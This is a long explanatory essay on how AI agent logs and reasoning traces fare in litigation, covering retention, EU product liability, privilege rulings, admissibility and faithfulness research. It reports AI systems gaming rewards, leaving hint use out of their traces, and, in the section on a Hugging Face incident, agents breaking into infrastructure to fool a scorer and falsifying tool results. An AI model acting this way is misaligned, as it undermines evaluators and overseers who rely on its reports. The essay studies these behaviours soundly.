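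The reported wording does not require a company to store a full reasoning trace. An event log with the instructions and human approvals could give prosecutors most of the account they want. But the memo warns that telling a system to "follow the law" does not by itself make a compliance programme effective. By the same logic, telling the agent to ignore health would do little to help the haulage firm if the firm could not check whether the agent obeyed.

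Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat retention choices that companies made to comply with privacy laws. A European company with a 30-day retention limit would be in a better position if it had written down its reasons when it set the limit rather than after an investigation began.

### Missing evidence under the EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive covers movable goods and software, including AI systems used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

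Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and damage to data that they do not use for professional purposes. A typical claimant might be a consumer who buys an agent to tidy a home computer and loses family photographs when the agent deletes the wrong folder.

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a claimant who would otherwise receive thousands of lines of JSON. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant.

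If the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. Unlike the severe sanctions under Rule 37(e), this presumption doesn't depend on the defendant's intent. The defendant can rebut it. The claimant must still prove the damage and that the defect caused it, though other presumptions can help establish causation.

The case is harder if the software company deleted the agent log two years earlier. The company could argue that the log was no longer "at its disposal" and that it therefore has not failed to disclose anything. That argument seems sound if the company deleted the log under an ordinary schedule and broke no duty by doing so. It would be weak if the deletion came after the customer complained. National rules on destroyed evidence may also apply.

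Missing logs can help the claimant in other ways. A court must presume a defect if a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the directive's recitals, this includes a product without the logging functions that the law requires. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, this presumption could therefore apply to a high-risk system that cannot record events. A court must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

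The time limits make short retention risky for manufacturers. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The manufacturer's liability usually lasts ten years from when the product went on the market. A log kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could therefore be deleted long before the company needs it to defend itself.

### Keeping too much or too little

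American companies have often reacted to the threat of sanctions by keeping far more records than they need, which the law does not require. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court recognised that companies commonly have retention policies partly to keep information from others, and that following such a policy is not ordinarily wrongful. A company risks sanctions if it keeps deleting records after it should have expected a claim.

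K&L Gates warns that keeping too much data creates its own burden and risk. The company may have to search, review and hand over any trace it stores, and an agent can produce thousands. In Europe, keeping personal data without a good reason breaches the GDPR.

Unread traces can also contain warnings. Suppose a purchasing agent writes that a supplier's invoices look fraudulent, then pays them anyway. Prosecutors might cite that warning to argue that managers deliberately avoided finding out about the fraud, especially if the company had stored a year of such warnings without checking any of them. The warning would not prove that any manager knew about the fraud.

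A company can also hurt itself by deleting a trace. Without entry 8, the haulage firm would lose its best evidence that its agent had followed the instruction to ignore health.

Keeping too little is usually the greater risk with event logs, because prosecutors, product liability courts and employment regulators all want to know what a system did, and a record of times and actions exposes less private information than the reasoning does. With reasoning traces that no specific law requires, keeping too much is often the greater risk, at least until someone complains. After a complaint, the firm should keep all the readable reasoning it has about the person concerned, including a guess about cancer that it would otherwise have had good reason to delete.

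## Do privilege and protective orders keep the logs confidential?

After Jana Novak complains, the haulage firm has to keep the hiring agent's log, but it may want to stop her from reading it. Privilege will rarely help, because the agent was screening applicants as ordinary business, and US privilege law protects legal advice and preparation for lawsuits. The firm has a much stronger privilege claim over the log of an agent that its lawyers run after the complaint. A protective order would let Novak's lawyers see a log but limit what they could do with it.

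Nearly all the rulings so far concern people's prompts and a chatbot's answers, so they apply to reasoning traces only by analogy. One December 2026 ruling involves an agent, but it concerns the files the agent could open, not its log.

### What each protection requires

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. An opponent can't overcome it just by showing a strong need for the material. The privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so Novak could still question the recruiter about events the recruiter had also described to the firm's lawyer. A client usually loses the privilege by sharing the communication with an outsider.

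Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representative prepares because of expected or current litigation, even if the documents never go to a lawyer. Under Rule 26(b)(3), a court can still order disclosure if the opponent has a substantial need for the material and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect opinion work product, meaning the mental impressions and legal theories of a party's lawyer or other representative. Showing the document to an outsider usually doesn't end the protection unless the outsider is an opponent or is likely to pass it to one.

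### Heppner, Warner and Morgan

Three federal judges considered these protections in early 2026 and reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February against Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner had used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on possible defence strategies, though his lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

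Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs, and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff considered it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but noted that Claude disclaims giving any. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but that didn't make them privileged. Even information that Heppner had learned from his lawyers lost its protection when he typed it into Claude.

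The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not prepared or requested the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff acknowledged that a magistrate judge in the same court had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction, but he disagreed with that decision.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a Michigan case, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reached the opposite result on 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment suit against Gilbarco, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti refused the demand because Rule 26 protects a party's own preparation, and because the material was in any case irrelevant or not worth the burden of producing. Using ChatGPT did not end the protection, he reasoned, because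 AI programs are "tools, not persons" and Warner had not disclosed anything to an opponent.

In *Morgan v. V2X* (March 2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell agreed that work-product protection can cover an unrepresented person's use of AI. She reasoned that people don't give up all privacy by using a service that collects their data, because otherwise everyone with a Gmail account would have done so. But she ordered the plaintiff, Archie Morgan, to name any AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents. He had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy, and V2X needed it to find out where its information had gone.

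| Case | User and purpose | Terms of the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Criminal defendant with lawyers, planning a defence on his own initiative | Public version of Claude; policy allowed training and disclosure | No protection |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer, preparing her case | ChatGPT; terms did not affect the result | Work product |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer, preparing his case | Tool not named; judge accepted that public tools collect data | Work product, but he had to name the tool |

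The outcomes differed even though the tools were similar. Rakoff read the work-product doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers. Warner and Morgan were acting as their own lawyers. Dominguez Braswell also pointed out that *Heppner* was a criminal case, whereas the civil rule expressly covers material prepared by a party. For a civil case such as Novak's, her reading is closer to the text of the rule.

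### Later rulings and appeals

In June, a Texas business court extended work-product protection beyond litigants without lawyers. Judge Grant Dorfman read a company executive's ChatGPT conversations in private and held that a non-lawyer's preparation for litigation can be work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He protected only some of the conversations, Martínez reports in *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product* (2026). He also ordered the executive to identify every document from the case he had put into ChatGPT, according to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026).

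The New York ruling that blocked a subpoena to OpenAI came a day later. The user, who was defending himself against a lender, had called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" into his legal research and drafts, according to The Law Reporters.

A Massachusetts trial court sided with Rakoff. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*, the court refused to protect ChatGPT's output as opinion work product because a tool has no mental impressions to disclose. The Michigan court also treated ChatGPT as a tool, but concluded from this that Warner hadn't shared her work with anyone. Both points could apply to a reasoning trace, which might then keep ordinary work-product protection without getting the stronger protection for a lawyer's opinions.

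No appeals court appears to have resolved the disagreement as of early December 2026. That may take years, since parties usually can't appeal a ruling on privilege until the case ends.

### Who ran the agent, and why?

If the haulage firm's outside lawyers used an agent to look for weaknesses in Novak's claim, its log would almost certainly be work product. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) compares a litigant's AI chat log to a legal pad full of strategy notes, and the comparison also suits a trace that records abandoned arguments. The lawyers' instructions and any reasoning that repeated their theories would be opinion work product. An idea the model came up with itself is harder to classify, but the lawyers could argue that their choice of questions led to it, so disclosing it would reveal their thinking. The protection would be weaker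 if an expert witness relied on the agent, as the Connecticut ruling on expert prompts shows.

Reasoning logs are less protected when the lawyers are advising on a contract and nobody expects a lawsuit. Work-product protection doesn't apply then, which leaves attorney-client privilege, and that requires a communication. Williams Mullen's *AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) cites courts that refused to treat lawyers' notes as privileged because the lawyers had never communicated the thoughts in them. By analogy, a log that nobody sends to the client might not be privileged, even though the advice based on it is. Passages that reveal what the client said in confidence should still be privileged.

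If the haulage firm runs the agent itself at its lawyers' direction, it has a better privilege claim than Heppner had. Rakoff suggested that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. He cited *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. But Rakoff didn't have to decide the point, and according to National Law Review, the most important unresolved case is a represented party using business-grade AI at a lawyer's direction.

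A written request from the lawyer before the run would strengthen the firm's claim, and so would a contract that bars the model company from training on the data. The model company's temporary copy should not destroy confidentiality by itself, any more than an email provider's copy does. But in *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the appeals court that decided *Kovel* refused to extend it to an investment banker who gave a lawyer new information instead of helping the lawyer understand what the client had said. An agent that searches mailboxes for evidence is more like the banker. Work-product protection would be a safer basis for withholding its log, if the firm was preparing for litigation.

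An employee who acts alone is in the weakest position. Suppose the recruiter reads entry 6, the guess about cancer, and asks a personal AI agent whether the firm could be sued. The log gets no protection under Rakoff's approach, though it might under the Texas approach if the recruiter was preparing for a lawsuit. Williams Mullen warns that forwarding AI-generated material to a lawyer is unlikely to make it privileged. If the recruiter also gave the agent the firm's legal advice, Novak could cite *Heppner* and argue that the advice was no longer privileged. The firm would reply that the privilege belongs to the company and that a recruiter has no authority to give it up.

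None of this protects the original hiring log. The agent wrote entry 6 while screening applicants, before anyone had asked for legal advice. Sending a copy to a lawyer would not make the log privileged.

### Can a mixed trace be split?

Courts often let a party black out the privileged parts of a document and hand over the rest, and nothing about a reasoning trace prevents this. The party must describe what it is withholding in enough detail for the opponent to challenge the claim. If the two sides disagree, a judge can read the material in private. In *Warner*, Judge Patti privately read two of the company's internal investigation reports and found them protected in full.

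Suppose that after Novak complains, the firm's lawyer asks the agent to assess her claim, and during the same run the agent changes her status from "reserve list" to "rejected". The status change is a business record that the firm must disclose, while the assessment is probably protected as work product. But the trace might also contain the sentence "her claim looks weak, so rejecting her now carries little risk", which is both a legal opinion and a reason for a hiring decision. Blacking it out would hide why Novak was rejected, so a judge could reasonably order the firm to disclose it.

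The tests for mixed material leave room for argument. For privilege, many federal courts ask whether legal advice was the main purpose of a communication, while the appeals court in Washington, DC, asks whether it was one of the significant purposes. The Supreme Court took a case on the question but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding. For work product, courts commonly ask whether the party would have created the document in much the same form without the prospect of litigation. The hiring agent would have written its usual screening notes anyway, so work-product protection doesn't cover them.

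The underlying facts remain available. If the lawyers' agent makes a list of rejected applicants with career gaps, the list may be protected, but Novak can ask for the applications and logs and compile her own. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a federal magistrate judge in the film studios' lawsuit against Midjourney required the studios to produce some data about their own use of AI, but found that Midjourney's broader requests were irrelevant or covered work product.

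The firm can also lose protection by using part of the material in court. Suppose its lawyers rerun Novak's application ten times without the career gap and the hospital email. If they present the three runs in which she still isn't invited, they will probably have to disclose the other seven.

An agent with memory might save a note about legal advice in one run and load it during an ordinary screening a week later. The advice would then appear in logs that recruiters and software vendors can read. Using a separate account and memory for legal work would be much easier than finding the advice in hundreds of traces later. In a federal case, the parties can also ask the judge to order that producing a privileged document does not waive the privilege, which is useful when nobody can check every line of thousands of logs.

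### Protective orders and the opponent's own AI

If the firm has to disclose the hiring log, it can ask for a protective order that restricts entry 6 and other applicants' CVs to the lawyers, their experts and the court, and requires everyone to destroy their copies when the case ends. The order would not guarantee secrecy at trial. The public has a strong right to see evidence that courts rely on, so judges generally require better reasons for sealing it than for restricting documents the parties exchange.

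Recipients of the log may want to analyse it with AI, which creates more copies. In 2025 a Minnesota federal court banned the parties in one case from putting confidential data into any generative AI platform, according to Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language*. The order in *Morgan* is less strict and allows AI tools if the provider's contract forbids training on the data, limits disclosure to what the service needs, and lets the user have the data deleted. Dominguez Braswell recognised that these conditions would rule out most cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

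In March 2026, Kansas Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell went further and barred both sides from uploading any discovery material, confidential or not, to public AI tools, as Smith explains in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026). One reason was that nobody can realistically retrieve a privileged document after a public model has trained on it. The plaintiffs objected that the ban would raise their costs and limit their freedom of speech. Mitchell answered that they could still use secure AI tools and publish non-confidential documents in other ways.

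*Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in the same court on 2 December 2026, raised the question of what counts as submitting a file to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who is defending himself in a trademark case, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive. He gave OpenAI's Codex, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, access to the folder through his ChatGPT account. The protective order required anyone who intended to "submit" confidential material to an AI tool to certify three safeguards in writing beforehand:

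- that they could delete the material from the tool
- that unauthorised people could not access it
- that the tool worked in a secure environment

Tillman had not certified anything. At a deposition in July, he said he had not uploaded anything but conceded that AI had examined an expert's report. According to Robinson's *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (2026), Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access to the files was submitting them.

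Tillman said he could erase the folder and the outputs on his own machine, but could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. Many companies would have the same problem, because several outside firms may hold copies of an agent's log. A party that promises to delete everything needs to trace those copies before it lets the agent open the folder.

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material. She ordered him to move the material out of his AI tools' reach and to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for arguing the sanctions motion. The deadlines run from 9 to 31 December. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with its help. She also declined to rewrite the clause, noting that Tillman's own proposed definition of "submission" would have covered what he did.

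Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* noted that earlier rulings had left open the consequences of breaking an AI clause. The Kansas decision gives one answer, but either side can still object to the district judge, and the decision depends on the wording of a particular order. Tillman would have had a better argument if the clause had mentioned only "uploading", so lawyers drafting such clauses should explicitly cover an agent's access to local files and the logs it creates.

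### Trade secrets in raw traces

A model company that receives a subpoena for the raw version of entry 6 would probably call it a trade secret. In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A large collection of raw traces could qualify because a competitor could learn from it. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding raw reasoning when it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024. Encrypting the traces and giving customers only summaries help show that a company tries to keep them secret.

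The argument is much weaker for a single trace whose content comes mostly from Novak's CV, her emails and the haulage firm's instructions. It is also harder to make because some open-weight models already show their full reasoning.

Courts can order a company to disclose even a real trade secret in discovery. The company resisting disclosure must normally show that the information is secret and that disclosure would cause harm. The judge then weighs that harm against the other side's need for the material. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court observed that orders forbidding all disclosure of trade secrets are rare, and that courts more commonly restrict who can see them. The protective order in *Morgan* already listed trade secrets among the information it covered.

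A judge could allow only outside lawyers and independent experts to see the raw traces. If the traces were especially sensitive, the experts could read them on a secure computer at the model company's office, as they often do with source code. Novak might never see the exact words about her own health, but her lawyer could use them to question the firm's witnesses. No court appears to have ruled on a trade-secret objection to a raw reasoning trace.

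### Should conversations with AI have their own privilege?

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege", arguing that people should be able to talk to an AI system as confidentially as they talk to a lawyer or doctor. Many people who can't afford a professional already ask chatbots about divorce, debt or symptoms. If they expect an opponent to read the exchange, they may leave out the facts that matter most. Dominguez Braswell's reasoning in *Morgan* supports this concern, though she did not propose a new privilege. She noted that chatbots simulate empathy and encourage people to share sensitive information, and that people often don't understand what happens to it.

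The main objection comes from the law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes in *Heppner*. Robbins argues that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. An AI model has no professional licence that could be revoked. A broad privilege would also hide a lot of evidence, including conversations in which someone plans a crime. Courts interpret even existing privileges narrowly because they hide evidence.

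Legislators could partly answer this objection by limiting the privilege to people seeking legal or medical help, with exceptions for crime and serious danger. They could also impose a professional's duty of confidentiality on the model company, which would give people someone to hold responsible. But a court would often have to read a long, wandering conversation to decide which parts qualified, and work-product protection already covers much of what people write while preparing for a lawsuit.

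Federal courts can recognise new privileges themselves. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court did so for psychotherapy, partly because every state already had a similar privilege. AI conversations have no comparable support in state law. In California's state courts, only the legislature can create a new privilege.

The case for a privilege is weakest for an agent like the haulage firm's, because nobody confided in it and secrecy would not make it more candid. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for confidential tenure reviews, though the university argued that disclosure would make reviewers less candid. The Court reasoned that those files might contain the only evidence of discrimination, and Entry 6 could be that evidence in Novak's case.

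## What can a reasoning trace prove?

Once Jana Novak has the hiring agent's log, she still has to persuade a judge to admit it as evidence and a jury to draw the conclusions she wants from it. An agent log can be strong evidence of what the agent did and what information it had. It is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because reasoning traces often omit things that influenced the model. On its own, the log proves little about what anyone at the haulage firm knew or intended.

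No US court appears to have ruled on whether a reasoning trace is admissible. The Federal Rules of Evidence deal with people's statements and ordinary computer records, so they apply to a trace only by analogy.

### Actions, information and reasons

If Novak wants to prove that the agent saved a rejection email, the best evidence in the log is the tool call and result in entry 7. A sentence in the reasoning trace saying so would be weaker evidence, because a model can write that it has saved a file when it hasn't.

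She would point to entry 5, which contains the email about her hospital appointment, to prove what information the agent had. A language model calculates each new word from the text it has been given, so if the email was in that text, the model processed it, whereas a human recruiter might never read an email in their inbox. Processing the email doesn't prove that it changed the outcome. Entry 6 proves a little more, because the words "hospital visit" show that the agent drew on the email when it assessed her.

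The agent's stated reasons raise two separate doubts: whether the jury may see the text at all, and whether the text is true.

### Is the log genuine?

Under Rule 901, a party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Novak could meet this low standard because the firm gave her the log, which courts often accept as sufficient. The firm would need more to use the log in its own defence. It could offer evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) that the process or system behind the log "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person, such as an engineer at the company hosting the agent, to certify this in writing instead of testifying. The other side must get notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

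Calling a trace "accurate" could mean that the software correctly stored the text the model wrote, or that the text explains the agent's decision. An engineer can certify the first but not the second. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a debate over whether the rule wrongly mixes authentication with reliability. In an October 2025 memo, the evidence committee's reporter warned that repealing the rule could make simpler machine records harder to authenticate.

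Rule 1002 generally requires the original when a party wants to prove what a document contains, and a summary of the reasoning written by a second model is not the original trace. Rule 1004 allows other evidence if no court process can obtain the original, or if the original no longer exists, unless the party offering the evidence destroyed it in bad faith. Novak could therefore offer the summary if the model company had already deleted the raw text. Showing that nobody has altered the log depends on how the firm stored it.

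### Can a machine make a "statement"?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and federal courts have usually held that information a machine generates by itself is not a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the appeals court that covers California held that coordinates labeling a marker on a Google Earth image were not hearsay if the program had generated them automatically, but would have been if a person had typed them.

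By analogy, entry 6 is not hearsay, because no person wrote it. The analogy is imperfect because coordinates come from a fixed calculation that an expert can check, whereas a language model produces sentences that, like human testimony, may be ambiguous, mistaken or misleading. The law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine output raises credibility problems that the hearsay rule was not designed to handle.

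Novak has a simpler answer for much of entry 6. She is trying to prove only that the agent considered the possibility that she has cancer, so the guess doesn't need to be true.

Rule 805 requires a separate justification for any human statement copied into the log. According to the memory note in entry 3, the payroll manager wanted reliable cover. If the manager wrote that in an email, Novak can probably use it as a work-related statement by an employee of the firm. But if the agent inferred it from leave records, the manager may never have said it.

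**Business records.** Rule 803(6) lets a party introduce hearsay from records that it regularly makes and keeps in its business. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at about the time of the event. The exception can cover opinions as well as events. It would help the firm introduce a recruiter's notes stored in the log, but the tool records probably don't need it because no person made them. The exception fits the reasoning trace badly because a model is not "someone with knowledge". Even if a judge applied it, Novak could argue that research on faithfulness shows that the source is untrustworthy.

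**The firm's own admissions.** If a court did treat the trace as a statement, Novak could argue that it was the firm's. Rule 801(d)(2) allows a party's own statements to be used against it, including statements it adopted or authorised and statements its employees or agents made about their work. A legal agent is a person or organisation, so an AI agent doesn't qualify automatically. Her better argument is that the firm authorised the system to write on its behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own words. That case concerned liability for wrong advice, and its reasoning applies better to an email the agent sends to an applicant than to a guess in the trace that nobody at the firm had read.

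The firm can't use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce its own helpful statements. But if Novak shows the jury entry 6 alone, Rule 106 lets the firm insist on adding any other part of the statement that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. Entry 8, where the agent dropped the rejection, would easily qualify. If the trace isn't a "statement", the wording of Rule 106 may not cover it, though a judge could probably allow the addition anyway under the general power to control how parties present evidence.

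### Would a jury believe too much?

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The firm would argue that jurors will read "maybe cancer treatment" as a confession. A trace looks like a private diary, and few jurors will know that a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its decision.

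That argument probably wouldn't keep entry 6 out. The entry concerns Novak's own application, it comes just before a draft rejection, and she may have no other evidence about the agent's reasons. A judge could admit the entry, let experts explain how traces work, and tell the jury not to treat the text as human testimony. The firm would have a stronger objection if Novak wanted to read out an offensive remark, unrelated to career gaps or health, from another applicant's log.

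### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has drafted a rule for AI evidence, but it is years from taking effect and may never do so. Proposed Rule 707, in the version set out in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The judge would have to apply the tests in Rule 702, which require that the evidence help the jury, rest on enough facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example of an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

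The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for public comment until 16 February 2026, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee reviewed the proposal on 7 May and decided not to advance it, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is now more than three years away. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

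The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The advocacy group WLF (2026) objected that, taken literally, "machine-generated evidence" includes any computer printout. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also pointed out that current law already lets in AI evidence without a human expert, which critics feared the rule would do.

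Even if the rule took effect, much of the hiring log would probably fall outside it. A record that the agent deleted a draft is not an expert opinion. When Novak offers entry 6, she isn't asking the jury to accept the agent's medical judgement. But if the firm offered entry 8 to prove that health did not influence the outcome, it would be using the model's text as an analysis of how the model works. A human expert would have to defend such a claim under Rule 702, and a court would have good reason to require the same of the firm even without a new rule.

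### How often do traces leave out the real reason?

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects what led the model to act. Researchers usually test this by changing something in the model's input and checking whether the trace mentions it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint about the answer. The six types of hint included a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace recorded its use of the hint. Claude's did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% and 19%. Traces that omitted the hint's use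 were longer on average than those that recorded it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

In another part of the study, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the worst model acknowledged it in about 40% of traces and the best in about 90%. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints suggesting that they had already given a particular answer, doing so about 36% of the time. A keyword search found hints mentioned in about 88% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers. So some newer models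 do much better than those Anthropic tested, but a lawyer can't assume that a particular model does. The gap between traces and answers also gives Novak a good reason to ask for more than entry 10, the report that the recruiter read.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the view that omitting a hint makes a trace unfaithful, and argues that an incomplete trace can still describe real steps in the model's reasoning. Its test adds a hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and considers only cases where the model switches to B. A trace might then give a genuine argument for B without mentioning the professor. The paper also warns against treating a mention of a hint as proof that it influenced the answer, since a trace can mention a hint that had no effect. Its experiments used three small and medium-sized models, so they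 provide little evidence of how often this happens in the strongest ones.

These tests start with cases where the hint made a difference and measure how often the trace mentions it. A jury has the reverse problem. It knows what the trace contains and must decide whether the suspected cause made a difference. Suppose, before reading the trace, a juror thinks it equally likely that health did or didn't influence the agent. Suppose also that the agent mentions health in 25% of runs where it matters and 5% of runs where it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives these results:

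- If the trace mentions health, the probability that it mattered is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 83%.
- If the trace doesn't mention health, the probability is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.95), or about 44%.

The 25% is Anthropic's average for Claude. The other figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for hiring agents. But they show why a suspicious passage can be much better evidence than a clean trace. Even a thousand traces with no mention of health prove much less than a firm might think.

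### The abandoned rejection

Novak's case is stronger than if the trace had only mentioned illness, because the agent's actions match what it wrote. It saved the draft seconds after leaning towards rejection and deleted it seconds after dropping the idea. This makes it more likely that the trace describes steps that affected the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the guess about illness caused the draft. The agent might have drafted the same email because of Novak's limited software experience and mentioned that reason only later.

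The deleted draft also did not harm Novak by itself, because nobody received it. She has to connect the guess to the decision to put her on the reserve list, or to her later rejection, but entry 8 lists experience as the only reason.

Novak can check the agent's claim in entry 8 that shortlisted candidates had at least four years' experience with the software. If one of them had only two, the stated reason would be false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination when it disbelieves an employer's explanation, as long as the rest of the evidence supports that inference. By analogy, a false statement in entry 8 could help Novak, though a model's mistake suggests a cover-up less strongly than a manager's lie does.

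What she must prove depends on the law she sues under. For federal disability claims, the appeals court that covers California requires proof that the employer would have acted differently without the actual or supposed disability. California employment law requires proof that the actual or supposed disability was a substantial motivating factor. A trace showing that the agent took a suspected illness seriously fits the state test better. To meet the federal test, she needs evidence of what would have happened if the agent had never seen the hospital email.

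### What investigators inferred from OpenAI's logs

The largest published attempt to establish agents' motives from their logs followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI gave six days of access to its records to investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, far more than most litigants could expect to get.

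"Motive" here means the goal that best explains what an agent did, and doesn't imply that it had feelings. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Part of the evidence came from the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled the reasons in each trace, and one agent could have several.

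| Reason in the trace | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign one main reason to each agent, it assigned understanding the scorer to about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records to about 30%. The investigators often found these two reasons hard to separate.

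The agents' other behaviour supports the conclusion. They had already spent days on joint projects to deceive the scorer, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which gave them less reason to look for one. The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI hadn't set it up to do so. The traces are therefore good evidence of what the agents believed, even where they were wrong.

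Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had not carefully checked the labels in the table. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it often made mistakes and was one of the two models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones. Falsified tool results matter in any lawsuit because lawyers would normally treat tool records as the more dependable part of a log.

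The outside investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so they couldn't change what that model knew about the scorer and test whether it still attacked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds less support than a second report normally would, because it says that the outside investigation informed its analysis.

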